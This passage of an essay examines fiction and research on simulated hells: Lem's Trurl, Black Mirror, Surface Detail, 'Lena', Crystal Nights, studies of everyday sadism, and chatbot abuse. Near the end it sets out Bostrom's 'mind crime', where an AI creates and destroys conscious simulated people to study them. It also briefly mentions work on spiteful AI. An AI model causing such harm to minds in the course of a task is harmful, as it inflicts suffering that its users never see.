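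This covers the retributive warden as well as the cruel one. It also covers many of the people who said in a survey that they would create a hell, although the survey measured sadism more narrowly and found only a modest correlation. Buhler accepts that the two kinds of motive may differ psychologically, but he is mainly concerned with how much suffering people might try to cause, and whether they enjoy it matters less for that.

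The broad definition of sadism covers both a judge who wants a murderer to suffer for ten years and then go free, and AM, which would never let anyone go. The judge's preference has limits that one could appeal to, so it seems better to use the narrower definition when identifying motives, and to remember that a person with a strict sense of justice can also want suffering for its own sake.

Buhler excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic. A bullfight spectator who admires the matador and gives no thought to the bull is callous, but he doesn't want the bull to suffer. The same is true of a ruler who has people flogged only to make the others work. If that is all Excelsius wants from his executions, he isn't a sadist on either definition, whatever Klapaucius calls him.

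Spite is different from sadism. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is sometimes intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Imagine a man who promises his dying brother that he will look after the brother's garden, then paves it over because his brother loved it. The man is spiteful, but he gains nothing a sadist would want, because his dead brother can't suffer. Buhler compares this to the difference between a utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences and one that counts pleasure and pain.

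Real cases usually involve both sadism and spite. Buhler thinks people rarely frustrate someone's wishes without caring how the victim reacts, and he cites a 2021 study by Lasko that found a correlation between the two traits. Buhler suggests that a sadist without spite might be happy to hurt people who consent, might prefer causing physical to psychological pain, and would want to witness the suffering or be certain it happened. Such a sadist would also ignore targets he believed had preferences but no feelings.

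AM acts from both hatred and pleasure in cruelty. When its starving captives reach a supply of canned food, they find nothing to open the cans with, which both frustrates and hurts them. AM keeps Ted alive because he wants to die. Daly is harder to classify, but his treatment of Walton seems at least partly spiteful, because Daly enjoys making a proud man do what he hates. He uses Walton as a footrest, and would probably have chosen something else if Walton had volunteered for it. Excelsius shows little sign of spite towards his new subjects, and would be delighted if they worshipped him willingly.

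Buhler wants to distinguish spite from sadism partly because some spite may be useful. Someone who will hurt a bully even when doing so harms himself is a less attractive target. As far as Buhler can see, sadism has no comparable benefit, so one might want to reduce it without making everyone more forgiving.

### Do the subjects in the box suffer?

A tormentor who wants worship or revenge could be content with convincing puppets, and so could a sadist who didn't know they were puppets. Trurl believes he has given Excelsius puppets of this kind. He boasts about it to his friend Klapaucius, another robot constructor, who accuses him of handing a whole civilisation to a tyrant.

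Trurl first replies that the kingdom is only a model, since it fits in a box. Klapaucius asks whether their own civilisation would become a model if another existed that was a hundred million times larger. For the inhabitants, a journey from the capital to the edge of the kingdom still takes months, and they work, suffer and die.

Trurl then says that the events in the box aren't genuine, because they happen only as he programmed them. When Klapaucius asks whether the tortures and beheadings are an illusion, Trurl admits that they really happen, but only as movements of electrons that he has arranged. Klapaucius gets him to agree that these processes organise themselves, and points out that the two of them are also made of moving electrons, though they experience the movements as fear, longing or thought.

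Klapaucius describes a series of dolls to explain how a copy could become the real thing. Beating a crude idol of wood or wax is only a mockery of torture. The next doll has a recording inside that makes it groan, and a better one begs for mercy. Later ones shed tears, bleed and fear death. If the imitation becomes perfect, he argues, "the semblance becomes the truth", and the builder has created real suffering.

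Trurl answers that electrons also move in a phonograph record, and nobody thinks a record has feelings. He says his subjects sob and fall in love because he set the parameters that way, and nobody can tell from the electrons in their heads whether they feel anything. Klapaucius replies that he would find only electrons in Trurl's head too, and that a record doesn't run errands or fall on its knees. He defines a sufferer as "one who behaves like a sufferer" and challenges Trurl to prove that the subjects do not feel.

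Trurl concedes that he can't prove the king's subjects are puppets. He designed the kingdom from the start to rule out such a proof, because a king who discovered that his subjects were puppets would lose interest in governing them.

Klapaucius's behavioural test is the weakest part of his case. An actor can behave like a sufferer without suffering, and at the end of Ellison's story Ted suffers terribly but can't scream, speak or weep. Klapaucius also asks too much when he demands proof that the subjects feel nothing, since nobody can prove that beyond all doubt even of a phonograph record. Trurl could reasonably have asked for some positive reason to think the subjects felt pain.

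The comparison with Trurl is stronger. Trurl is a machine, and if moving electrons can produce his feelings, he can't dismiss his subjects' feelings merely because they consist of the same thing. He would have to find a relevant difference in how the electrons are organised, and he has already admitted that his subjects are self-organising. A philosopher who thinks only living tissue can be conscious could still reject the argument, but Trurl can't do so on those grounds without denying his own consciousness.

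Klapaucius also raises a problem for anyone who wants to fool a tormentor with puppets that feel nothing. Figures that scream on cue can fool a Pavulean who tours Hell for an afternoon, but Excelsius means to rule forever and can interfere with anything in the kingdom. His subjects therefore have to remember past insults, form conspiracies and respond sensibly to whatever he does. The easiest way to make them convincing might be to give them minds that can suffer, as with the AI system that poses as God for a religious user.

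Trurl hurries back to take the kingdom away, but he can't bring himself to destroy it. He thinks of holding an election, but Klapaucius reminds him that he designed its people to be lords and vassals. Neither knows whether Trurl could change that without tampering with their minds. When they arrive, the subjects have broken out of the box, settled the asteroid, discovered atomic energy and put Excelsius into orbit as a moon.

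### Everyday sadists

The psychologists Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested whether ordinary people will hurt others for pleasure in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). In their first experiment, 71 participants chose whether to kill insects, help the experimenter kill them, clean dirty toilets or put a hand in painfully cold water. Those who chose to kill dropped live bugs with names like Muffin into a modified coffee grinder. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier protected the bugs.

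Nineteen people, or 26.8%, chose to kill the bugs, and another 19 chose to help kill them. Twenty-four chose to clean toilets and nine chose the cold water. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses were more likely to choose killing, even after the researchers allowed for disgust, fear of bugs and other unpleasant personality traits. Among those who killed, the more sadistic participants enjoyed it more. Many of the less sadistic ones may have chosen killing because they disliked cleaning toilets.

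In the second experiment, participants could blast white noise at an innocent opponent who never retaliated. *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that sadists were the only people with a "dark" personality trait who made the noise louder when they realised that their victim wouldn't fight back. Some participants had to complete a tedious counting task to earn each blast, according to the association's *Everyday Sadism*. Only sadists would do this extra work, although people with other dark traits were cruel when it was easy.

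These experiments were small, and a burst of noise is far milder than what AM does. But the counting task is a useful test of motive because the participants had nothing else to gain from it, weren't punishing anyone, and faced no threat from their victim. Daly also works hard to hurt people who can't resist, though he gets an obedient crew in return.

In *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019), David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian reported eight studies with a total of 2,255 people. More sadistic participants were more aggressive towards both innocent people and people who had provoked them. They enjoyed the aggression while it lasted, but only if they thought their target had suffered. Afterwards they tended to feel worse.

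Sadists' need to believe that the victim is suffering supports Trurl's view of his customer. A sadist with a simulated victim has a reason to look for signs that it is only a puppet, and to want a more convincing one if he finds them. The bad mood afterwards is harder to interpret, because it might put some sadists off or make them try again, as AM has for 109 years without becoming any happier.

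Psychologists also disagree about whether sadism must involve pleasure. Some include people who are cruel because they want power over others, which would make Daly a much clearer case. A questionnaire that includes this motive may identify different people from one that asks only about enjoyment. One item on such a questionnaire, about humiliating others to keep them in line, could describe a strict sergeant as well as a sadist.

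### Malevolent rulers

A sadist who governs a country can do far more harm than an everyday sadist with a noise machine. David Althaus, who later worked on the survey about creating a hell, considered this danger with Tobias Baumann in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They use "malevolent" for people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as likely examples. They argue that such people can be good at getting power because they are ruthless, manipulative and eager to dominate.

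Althaus and Baumann recommend research on malevolence, including tests that a clever candidate for high office couldn't cheat. They also discuss political reforms and, as Buhler notes, using genetic enhancement and uploading to select against malevolent traits. Selection matters more with uploading because a mind can be copied. If a society began with uploads of a few people and one was a sadist, copying might soon produce a million sadists.

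Their evidence is mostly historical and psychological, and Stalin's personality can no longer be tested directly. His cruelty also helped him stay in power, as Excelsius's once did, so it is hard to say how much of it he wanted for its own sake. But a ruler can be dangerous without being a pure sadist. Someone who feels no sympathy and likes to dominate will accept far more suffering in pursuit of his goals than most people would.

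Stories about simulated worlds also suggest a limit to screening leaders. Ordinary tyrants need soldiers, informers and officials, and winning their support gives others a chance to notice what the tyrants are like. Excelsius lost his first kingdom because his subjects rebelled. Daly needed no supporters and would never have been screened for high office, because he can't even control his own staff. If conscious copies ever became cheap to make, restricting who could make them would matter at least as much as screening presidents.

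Buhler thinks it very unlikely, by default, that anyone would sadistically cause suffering on an astronomical scale. He worries that campaigns against sadism could backfire by spreading the ideas that encourage it. He also warns that removing sadists might increase other risks, for example by leaving more agents alive to fight each other. These concerns are speculative, but they are reasons to be careful about publicity.

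### Users who abuse chatbots

Some people already mistreat artificial companions. In January 2022 the website Futurism reported that users of Replika, an app that provides a customised chatbot friend or partner, were insulting and threatening their chatbots and posting the results online. One user said he routinely abused his chatbot, apologised the next day and then was nice to it again. People who boast about such abuse online are a poor guide to how common it is.

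They also don't show that these users are sadists. A person who believes a chatbot feels nothing can't be trying to make it suffer, though he may enjoy the apology it produces or be angry with somebody else. In Buhler's example, a sadist without spite would leave ChatGPT alone if he thought it had preferences but no feelings. The worrying user thinks the chatbot might be conscious and finds the abuse more exciting for that reason.

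In August 2025 Anthropic allowed its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to end some conversations in its consumer chat apps. It intended this ability for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, such as demands for sexual content involving children. The models were to end a chat only as a last resort after trying to redirect the user, or if the user asked. They were not to do so when someone might be at immediate risk of harming themselves or others.

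Anthropic said it was still highly uncertain whether Claude or any similar model had moral status, and presented the change as an easy precaution in case the models' welfare mattered. In tests before release, Opus 4 had avoided harmful tasks, shown what the company called apparent distress when users persisted, and tended to end abusive conversations when it could. Trurl's objection has some force here, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people often protest against cruelty, so a model could produce the same protests without feeling anything. Anthropic didn't claim that the behaviour proved Opus 4 had feelings.

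The exit is also limited. An abusive user can immediately start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue from there, much as an interrogator could restart a copy from before its last answer. He could also download a freely available model and run it on his own computer, where he would make all the rules, as Daly does on his private server.

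## Who makes money from virtual torment, and why does it continue?

A virtual hell can also be a business. Its owner doesn't need a grudge against the inmates or a theory about what they deserve, as long as somebody pays him. In *Black Mirror* the customers are tourists visiting a roadside museum, and in *Surface Detail* they are civilisations that rent space on a rich man's computers.

### Clayton Leigh's contract

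In the *Black Mirror* episode "Black Museum" (2017), Rolo Haynes exhibits objects connected with crimes. His main attraction is the mind of Clayton Leigh, whom the state executed for murdering a reporter. Rolo uploaded it as Clayton died and now displays it as a hologram in a cell. When a visitor pulls a lever, the hologram feels the full pain of the electric chair.

According to Black Mirror Wiki's *Black Museum*, Rolo wanted to exhibit celebrities but turned to convicted killers because of problems with rights. Clayton hoped Rolo's technology would prove him innocent. Rolo instead offered him a deal in which his relatives would get most of the profits if he signed over the rights to his digital self and the state then executed him. His wife, Angelica, objected that he was selling his soul. Clayton replied that it was just a computer simulation, and she asked why Rolo needed his permission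 if that was so.

If the simulation felt nothing, Clayton was only licensing his likeness, but if it could feel, he was agreeing to torture without knowing it. He was also facing death, worried about money for his children, and still hoping for a pardon that would cancel the arrangement. A well-informed person who consents to pain can normally change his mind, as a boxer can refuse to come out for the next round, but when Clayton's copy begs a visitor not to pull the lever, she pulls it anyway.

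Every visitor who electrocutes Clayton takes home a keychain that holds another conscious copy of him, permanently stuck in the moment of electrocution. These copies remember signing the contract, but they didn't exist when Clayton signed it. If remembering the murder doesn't make Joe Potter's copy guilty of it, then remembering the signature doesn't mean Clayton's copies gave their consent.

### How the crowd changed

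Few visitors were interested in just looking at Clayton. They came to pull the lever that shocked him, and at first Rolo had trouble fitting them all in. He limited each shock to ten seconds, because more than 15 at full voltage would have erased the copy. A businessman with only one exhibit has a reason to keep it working, so the profit motive limited the cruelty somewhat but still allowed a great deal of it.

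Angelica then started a campaign that drove away the tourists and families. The protesters lost interest once it was clear that the state wouldn't exonerate Clayton. The visitors who still came were mostly loners and sadists, too few to pay the bills, so Rolo let a rich man pay cash for a longer, 14-second shock. It left Clayton barely responsive, and then even the sadists stopped caring about him. The New Republic describes many of the visitors as motivated by racist sadism. Clayton was black, and the later customers included wealthy white supremacists.

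The protest drove away visitors who could feel ashamed of being there. Rolo then depended on the customers who most wanted to cause pain, and he broke his own safety rule to keep them. A campaign that cuts a hell's income without closing it may temporarily make things worse for the inmates. But if the protesters had stayed a little longer, Rolo might have gone out of business before the rich man arrived.

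Closing the museum wouldn't have helped the copies in the keychains. If 100 people a day pulled the lever and each took a keychain home, after a year there would be 36,500 copies in constant pain. The hologram suffers only when somebody pays, but a copy in a keychain keeps suffering even after the owner has forgotten it. Clayton's daughter, Nish, eventually kills Rolo, ends her father's suffering and burns down the museum. She doesn't look for the souvenir keychains, and she leaves with a new one that holds a copy of Rolo.

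### Would a fake have sold as well?

Rolo could have exhibited an unfeeling puppet instead. Those who came for a thrill would have enjoyed it just as much, as people enjoy a ghost train without believing in the ghosts. Those who wanted justice would have been satisfied only as long as they believed a real murderer was in pain. The sadists would also have needed to believe that a real person was in pain, but wouldn't have cared whether he was guilty.

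In the episode, the families who stayed away once the protests made visiting embarrassing presumably had no strong need for Clayton to suffer. The sadists kept coming until he stopped reacting, which fits the experiments in which sadistic people enjoyed aggression only if they thought it had hurt someone.

A convincing fake mind would have earned Rolo the same money. He may have used a real one because he already had the equipment, but he also seems to enjoy his work. In an essay on *Black Mirror* for the magazine *Horrified*, Sophia Adamowicz writes that he sounds almost euphoric when he describes the copies in the keychains as "Always on. Always suffering." He is talking to a customer, though, so he may just be trying to make a sale.

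Rolo also insists that Clayton was guilty, though Nish reminds him of evidence to the contrary. He has a commercial reason to say so, because visitors who believe they are punishing a murderer can enjoy pulling the lever and still think well of themselves.

"White Bear" is a purer case of entertainment sold as justice. Victoria Skillane filmed her fiancé as he murdered a girl the two of them had kidnapped. Her punishment takes place in a "Justice Park", where she wakes every morning with no memory of who she is. Armed actors hunt her while visitors follow and film her on their phones, as she once filmed the girl. At the end of the day, a curtain rises and she discovers that she is on a stage in front of an audience. The host, Baxter, tells her what she did. When she begs him to kill her, he answers that she always says that. He then painfully wipes her memory for the next day's visitors.

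Visitors come to see Victoria terrified, so the show depends on wiping her memory every night. If she remembered the day before, she would know that the hunters weren't going to kill her. The wipe makes little sense as retribution, because she spends most of each day not knowing what she has done or why people are chasing her.

Many visitors might not mind if an actress played Victoria. Adamowicz thinks they already treat the torture as a performance that is somehow unreal. Those who came to see a child's killer suffer would feel cheated if they found out she was an actress. The park satisfies both groups, and visitors don't have to decide which one they belong to. Stoch (2025) argues in *Violence in Hyperreality* that a punishment like this can exist only if it is socially accepted and profitable. These conditions support each other because public approval brings in visitors, and a park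 full of ordinary families makes the punishment look normal.

### Audiences at real executions

Public executions drew paying spectators too. At Tyburn, London's main place of execution until 1783, the owners of wooden stands sold seats. According to a much-repeated story, they raised their prices in 1758 for the hanging of Dr Florence Hensey, a convicted spy, and the crowd wrecked the stands when a reprieve arrived. If the story is true, these customers wanted to see a death, though a convincing imitation might have satisfied them.

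In November 1849 Charles Dickens and some friends rented a roof for ten guineas overlooking the London gaol where Frederick and Maria Manning were to hang for murder. Dickens wrote to *The Times* that he had gone to observe the crowd, and that its wickedness and levity horrified him. He asked the government to carry out hangings inside prison walls, leaving aside whether hanging was right.

Street sellers also offered souvenirs, and they told the journalist Henry Mayhew that they had sold two and a half million printed sheets about the Mannings. The trade flourished even though much of it consisted of fakes, since printers often had a prisoner's last words ready before he had spoken them.

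The historian V. A. C. Gatrell, in *The Hanging Tree* (1994), found that some people came to English hangings out of curiosity or for the excitement, while others pitied the condemned or wanted to see them die bravely. He doubted that kindness ended public hangings. He argued that respectable people had become squeamish and ashamed of the crowds, and that the 1868 law that moved hangings inside prisons mainly spared their own feelings. Pieter Spierenburg's *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), a study centred on Amsterdam, gives sympathy a larger role. Spierenburg argued that members of the elite increasingly identified with the person on the scaffold, and that stable states had less need to display their power there.

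On either account, losing the audience didn't end the punishment. Britain went on hanging people in private until 1964, and the privacy may have made hanging easier to keep. Spectators can explain why somebody opens a hell like Rolo's, but a government that runs one for other reasons may prefer not to have an audience.

### The landlord of the Hells

Over a century, Joiler Veppers, the richest man in his civilisation, has gathered about 70% of the galaxy's Hells on his country estate, without selling admission to them. *Surface Detail by Iain M. Banks*, a review on the website Fantasy Literature, points out the humour in somebody having to be "hosting Hell" if hell is an online game. The arrangement is also plausible, because a government that sends its dead to another planet doesn't have to guard the machines or account for the electricity they use, and its citizens are unlikely to come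 across the building.

Veppers hosts virtual hells for money. He would presumably host heavens for the same fee, and he doesn't need the inmates to feel anything as long as his clients believe they do. He is also cruel, though that doesn't explain his business. He owns a young woman, Lededje Y'breq, whose body is tattooed down to the bones and internal organs to mark her father's debt to him. He rapes her repeatedly, and murders her when she tries to escape.

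Veppers's contracts will become worthless if the opponents of the Hells win the simulated war, and he can't simply cancel them first. He has made a secret deal to have the machines destroyed, which would release him from the contracts, and he plans to let the Culture, Banks's utopian society, take the blame. Many real contracts excuse a supplier who can't deliver because of a war or a natural disaster, but not one who arranged the disaster himself.

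It may seem odd that he wants to get out when, as Letson notes, the side that supports the Hells is winning. A simple example shows how this could make sense. Suppose clients pay Veppers 10 units a year for a Hell that costs him 8 to run. Suppose also that a ban would end the payments but leave him with the costs, perhaps because his clients still had a claim to the minds he was storing. If the chance of a ban is *p*, his average profit per year is

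10(1 − *p*) − 8 = 2 − 10*p*

He loses money on average if the chance of a ban is above 20%. At 30%, the supporters of the Hells are still clear favourites to win, but he loses an average of 1 unit a year. The figures are invented, and the costs in the novel may be different. Still, a supplier with thin margins and a contract he can't leave can want a way out even if he expects the supporters to win.

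*The devil is in the surface detail* (Sales, 2010) asks why Veppers waits thirty years before carrying out his plot. One possible answer is that he needs someone else to make the attack. The opponents of the Hells have little reason to break their word while they still think they can win. Once they are losing, they want to destroy the machines running the Hells, and Veppers knows where they are.

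### Why nobody switches it off

A hell can keep running after the original reason for it has disappeared. The most obvious cause is cost. Somebody has to request a prison's budget every year, but a simulation that is already running may be so cheap that it continues until somebody decides to stop it. A Pavulean finance minister who no longer believed in deterrence might leave Hell running because closing it would save little money and cause a row.

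Contracts make this worse because they can keep a hell running after both parties have lost interest. Veppers wants to leave, and some of his clients might too, but whichever side acted first would have to approach the other and perhaps pay a penalty. A client that ended its contract openly would also have to admit that it had one.

Closing the Hells would also hurt the people who run and defend them. Operators would lose their fees, and politicians have built careers on defending the institution. The Pavulean politician's case for Hell is poor, but if he gave it up, he would have to explain why he had helped to torture the dead for nothing. Some civilisations, according to a review on longform.social, consider their Hells integral to their religion or their idea of themselves, so lower costs or a better deterrent wouldn't persuade them to stop.

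Inmates can do little to change this because they don't vote, pay, strike or write to newspapers, and the operator decides whether anybody hears them. Clayton had a wife outside who could organise a protest, but most of the Pavulean dead have relatives who don't know where they are. Two academics had to break into Hell to produce one witness.

Even laws that protect uploaded minds can leave some of them trapped. Rolo's museum also contains a toy monkey that holds the mind of Carrie, a young mother. After an accident left her in a coma, Rolo moved her mind into her husband's head, and later into the toy, where she can say only that the monkey loves you or that it needs a hug. The United Nations has since banned transferring people into containers that can't express at least five emotions, and it is also illegal to delete her. But nobody has to give her a better home, so she stays in a display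 case.

Carrie's situation shows that anyone who closes a hell would have to decide what to do with the inmates. Switching off the machines may kill them, and moving them requires somewhere to put them and someone to look after them. Some inmates would prefer death, as Victoria does every evening. But an official unsure whether deletion was mercy or mass murder might put off the decision, and the inmates would continue to suffer until he made it.

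Outsiders also have reasons not to intervene. When Lededje comes back to life aboard a Culture ship, she finds that the Culture won't act against Veppers, partly because he is so important in his own society. In her Strange Horizons review, Nussbaum quotes Lededje's shocked question: "his position, his money protects him even here?" The Culture could easily defeat him, but it is reluctant to punish him because that would mean interfering in another civilisation's affairs. An agent sets out to stop Lededje from killing him.

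### The War in Heaven

The dispute over the Hells threatened to cause a real war, so the two sides moved it into a simulation with fixed rules. This War in Heaven has lasted several decades when the novel begins. Vatueil, one of the soldiers opposed to the Hells, dies in one battle after another and returns each time in a new one. He besieges a castle, and later fights as a microscopically thin clump of molecules that squeezes through cracks in deep ice. The Culture hates the Hells but stays out of the fighting and has agreed to accept the result.

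The arrangement avoids permanent deaths because the battles are simulated. A civilisation may also find it easier to give up its Hell after losing a war it agreed to fight than after being told that it is wicked. But the outcome depends on which side fights better, which has nothing to do with whether the Hells should exist. The inmates have no say in the arrangement, although they have far more at stake than either side.

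The Hells keep running while the armies fight, so their supporters are in no hurry to end the war, and the inmates suffer for longer. If a Hell ran at an hour for every second outside, thirty years of war would last 108,000 years for the inmates. Opponents could have demanded that both sides pause the Hells until the war was over, and the operators could have restarted them if they won. Supporters who regarded the punishment as eternal would have lost nothing from a pause, though they might have had to admit that the punishment could be postponed.

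As defeat approaches, Vatueil and his colleagues decide to cheat. They try to hack the war, and when this fails, they conspire with several other species to destroy the machines in the real world. Nussbaum observes that some of their allies are merely opportunistic, as is Veppers. The plan risks starting the real war that the simulation was meant to prevent.

Sales objects that Banks has rigged the moral argument by making the Hells so horrible, and their defenders' case so empty, that the reader has to forgive their opponents for breaking a solemn agreement. The objection is fair, because if either side may ignore the war's result whenever it feels strongly enough, nobody will settle a dispute this way again, and the next one may be fought with real weapons. But the inmates never agreed to the war, and it is hard to see why a promise between their torturers and distant sympathisers should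 oblige anyone to leave them in pain.

The Culture behaves no better than Vatueil, though more discreetly. Its agents help the attack on Veppers's estate succeed while appearing to try to stop it, and they arrange for his secret deal to become public. Fantasy Literature describes this as the Culture deciding it knows best and breaking its promise. An alien species with no earlier part in the story then intervenes to prevent a wider war, which Nussbaum considers rather too convenient.

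The attack works largely because Veppers has gathered so many Hells in one place and wants to be rid of them. If they had been spread among many landlords on different planets, the conspirators would have needed a secret deal with each landlord. Even when the Hells are all on one estate, destroying the hardware ends a Hell only if nobody has a backup. A civilisation that considered its Hell sacred would have strong reason to keep one, and could run it on another landlord's machines.

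## Can a simulated world become a hell without anyone intending it?

Veppers doesn't care whether the inmates on his estate suffer, but his clients want them to. In other stories, even the customer has no interest in suffering. He wants toast, a forecast or a clever machine, and a mind inside a computer suffers while supplying it. The operator may hurt that mind on purpose to get what he needs, or may only fail to prevent its pain.

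### Greta's toast

While befriending Joe Potter's copy in "White Christmas", Matt Trent describes his old job, which was to train copies to serve the people they came from. A wealthy woman called Greta has paid a company to copy her mind so that the copy can run her house, controlling the heating, keeping her diary and making toast exactly as she likes it. The copy wakes up believing that it is Greta and refuses to work. Matt gives it a simulated body in an empty white room, where it can't sleep and has nothing to do, and makes three weeks pass for it in a few seconds. When it still refuses, he puts it through six months. It comes out begging for a task and obeys from then on.

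Matt isolates the copy to make it work, and would presumably skip the six months if a copy agreed at once. He is careful not to overdo it, telling Joe that too much time alone can break a copy's mind and that the broken ones may end up as cannon fodder in computer games. Greta only wants a well-run house, and the episode gives no sign that she knows how Matt got it for her.

Ordinary software could do every one of these jobs. The copy's only advantage is that it already knows Greta's tastes. Without it, she would have to fill in a questionnaire and put up with badly made toast for a few days. If she insisted on a copy, the company could offer it books and conversation, and pause it between tasks so that it never had to wait. But Greta will notice only how well her toast is made, so the company has little reason to spend anything on the copy's comfort.

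The company calls these copies "cookies", also the name of the small files that websites leave on a computer. When Joe objects to what happened, Matt replies that a copy made of code isn't real. Yet he chose boredom because he expected it to work on the copy as it would on a woman. He could still believe that the copy only behaves as if it were bored, but he has no better evidence for this than Trurl had for his similar belief about his subjects.

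### A scan that works forever

In "Lena" (2021), by the British writer Sam Hughes (pen name qntm), copies of one man suffer on a far larger scale, though no copy ever speaks. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that runs properly on a computer. Researchers made it in 2031 from Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and at first asked his permission for every copy. American courts later ruled that he had no right to control the scan, and it became the most widely copied brain. Acevedo came to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted. According to the article, the copies have together lived through more than 152 billion subjective years.

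GreaterWrong's *fiction lena mmacevedo*, a forum discussion, describes the scan MMAcevedo as an initially compliant worker that anyone may copy. Each copy wakes up cheerful and curious about its task because Acevedo was scanned before people knew what happens to uploads. Later volunteers knew more, so operators have to put their scans through procedures with names like "red-washing" before they cooperate. The article never explains these terms. If the procedures resemble Matt's white room, their operators also use pain as a means. MMAcevedo doesn't need them, so its suffering is mostly a side effect of overwork. Under heavy workloads, a copy can develop serious mental illness within a year or two of subjective time.

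On suitable tasks, a copy of MMAcevedo works for 99.4% of the time it is running, which leaves less than nine minutes in every 24 hours for anything else. Giving it one day off a week would reduce its output by about a seventh, while replacing a copy that has gone mad costs almost nothing, because the operator can start the same file again. An employer of humans has to find and train a replacement. The operator could also run each copy for a single good day and then restart from the original file. This would prevent most of the distress and lose only what the copy had learned about the job, though some people would consider ending each copy to be killing a person.

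The supposed encyclopedists write about workloads and cooperation protocols, so readers have to work out for themselves that someone is being driven mad. One GreaterWrong reader asked whether ordinary people in this future consider the practice acceptable. Another pointed to factory farming, which continues even though many people object to it. The comparison seems right to me in one respect, since shoppers see the price of a chicken but not the conditions it lived in.

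The title of "Lena" refers to a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. A reader in the MetaFilter thread *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022) points out that they did so without her consent and later against her explicit wishes. The thread discusses a follow-up post in which qntm insists that the story isn't about uploading. Another reader had already made much the same point, writing that the uploading is "far-fetched" but the inhumanity is not.

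### The city that replaced the pollsters

In Galouye's *Simulacron-3*, about a quarter of all jobs involve opinion polling, and everyone finds the pollsters a nuisance. According to Switchel Philosopher's *simulacron 3* (2019), the engineer Hannon Fuller solves this by simulating a city of 10,000 people, whose behaviour his company can study without asking anybody questions. The company uses the city for work such as testing a new soap, and the simulated people's distress does not help it do that.

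Other questions are more dangerous. To find out how people would react to a food shortage, the company would have to create one and use the inhabitants' hunger as a means of getting an accurate answer. The company's owner, Horace Siskin, already has political plans for the simulator. *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* (Yoke, 2019) explains that he wants Fuller's successor, Doug Hall, to reprogram it to present him as the ideal presidential candidate. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *Simulacron-3* page, his aim is a one-party state. Given those ambitions, he might well want to use the simulator to learn how frightened people vote.

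The inhabitants also risk deletion if they learn too much. Another LibraryThing reader says some of them begin to suspect their world is false, and Hall has to decide whether to erase them. Erasing them protects the data, because people who think their city is fake no longer behave like normal customers. Hall's colleagues call the inhabitants "ID units", which makes erasing one sound like replacing a faulty part.

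When Galouye was writing, public opinion could already be modeled without creating anyone who could suffer. One reader on the site connects the novel with the Simulmatics Corporation, an American company that claimed it could predict how people would vote. For the 1960 presidential election, it sorted voters into 480 types and calculated how each would respond to particular issues. Fuller's city would probably make better predictions, so avoiding harm would mean accepting less accuracy or continuing to use pollsters.

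Hall discovers that his own world is also a simulation. Its operator is his double in the world above, who has become a sadist, according to Yoke. The novel is therefore only partly about unintended harm. A simulation built for research gives enormous power to whoever controls it, and its designers can't be sure that this person will share their purpose or keep to it.

### Famine as a teaching method

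In *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), the billionaire Daniel Cliff owns an extraordinarily fast processor and wants to evolve conscious, human-level intelligence on it. He believes whoever does this first will be unstoppable. He tries to hire Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher, and tells her that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering. She asks what right they have to inflict any. She says humans also evolved through suffering, but nobody inflicted it deliberately, and we could not have come into existence any other way. She would rather take a thousand years to get it right than succeed in a decade by his methods. She goes back to writing software for robots that learn alongside human infants.

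Cliff hires Lucien Crace instead, and they fill a simulated planet with crab-like creatures called Phites. When two groups in one region show promise, Cliff says "Select them" without mentioning the rest, and Crace instantly erases ten million others. Cliff thinks the erasure is painless. If he is right, selection doesn't require suffering, because a breeder only has to decide which creatures will have descendants.

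The famines begin once the Phites are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees but still have no real language. Crace blights their crops and offers new food that they can get only by planning and communicating better. The hunger is meant to make the Phites smarter, because Cliff believes they would stay stupid if they were comfortable. Hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Cliff considers altering their bodies so that they die faster, but Crace warns that this would shorten a period of "intense motivation" and reduce the chances of success.

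A quicker death would mainly have slowed Cliff down. Years later he reveals the truth to a Phite his software names Primo, who suggests an even gentler option. Cliff could have waited for the computer he really needed, or left the job to his grandchildren. He could also have stopped time in the simulation until then without the Phites noticing. Cliff replies that a war is coming and he needs allies. Crace later calls this war a fantasy and says he worked on the project because Cliff paid him extremely well.

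Cliff feels sorry for the Phites but tells himself that their suffering is "a shallow thing", little more than the reflex that pulls his hand from a flame before he feels any discomfort. Then the Phites learn to talk, and he finds grief in a list of their topics. That night he orders an end to death. Cliff had relied on language as his test while the tribes starved, but the Phites could probably suffer before they could talk about it.

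Cliff's reform creates new misery. There is no room for a growing population of immortals, so he ends births, and couples go on trying to shape infants that never come to life. Software called the Thought Police keeps their laments from spreading. Their grief is a side effect that does nothing for the project, but Cliff also keeps food scarce enough to make the Phites go on inventing. They finally escape into a universe of their own and take his hardware with them. Cliff learns nothing from this, and in his hospital bed he dreams of owning a universe and of the workers he will need there. A reviewer in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) compares him with Frankenstein and admits to cheering for the Phites.

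### Mind crime

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a danger similar to Fuller's city in *Superintelligence* (2014), but with an AI running the simulation. He used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI system does to minds inside its own computations. Such a system might create trillions of simulated people, detailed enough to be conscious, to study human psychology. It might expose them to various stimuli, observe their reactions and destroy them when it had learned enough, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment.

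A simulated world could become a hell even if the system running it weren't hostile. Modeling how someone thinks helps predict what she will do, and a sufficiently detailed model of a mind might itself be a mind. A system asked how the public would react to an epidemic might therefore create thousands of frightened people as an intermediate step. Its users would see only a graph, so unlike an interrogator seeking a confession, they wouldn't know they had captives.

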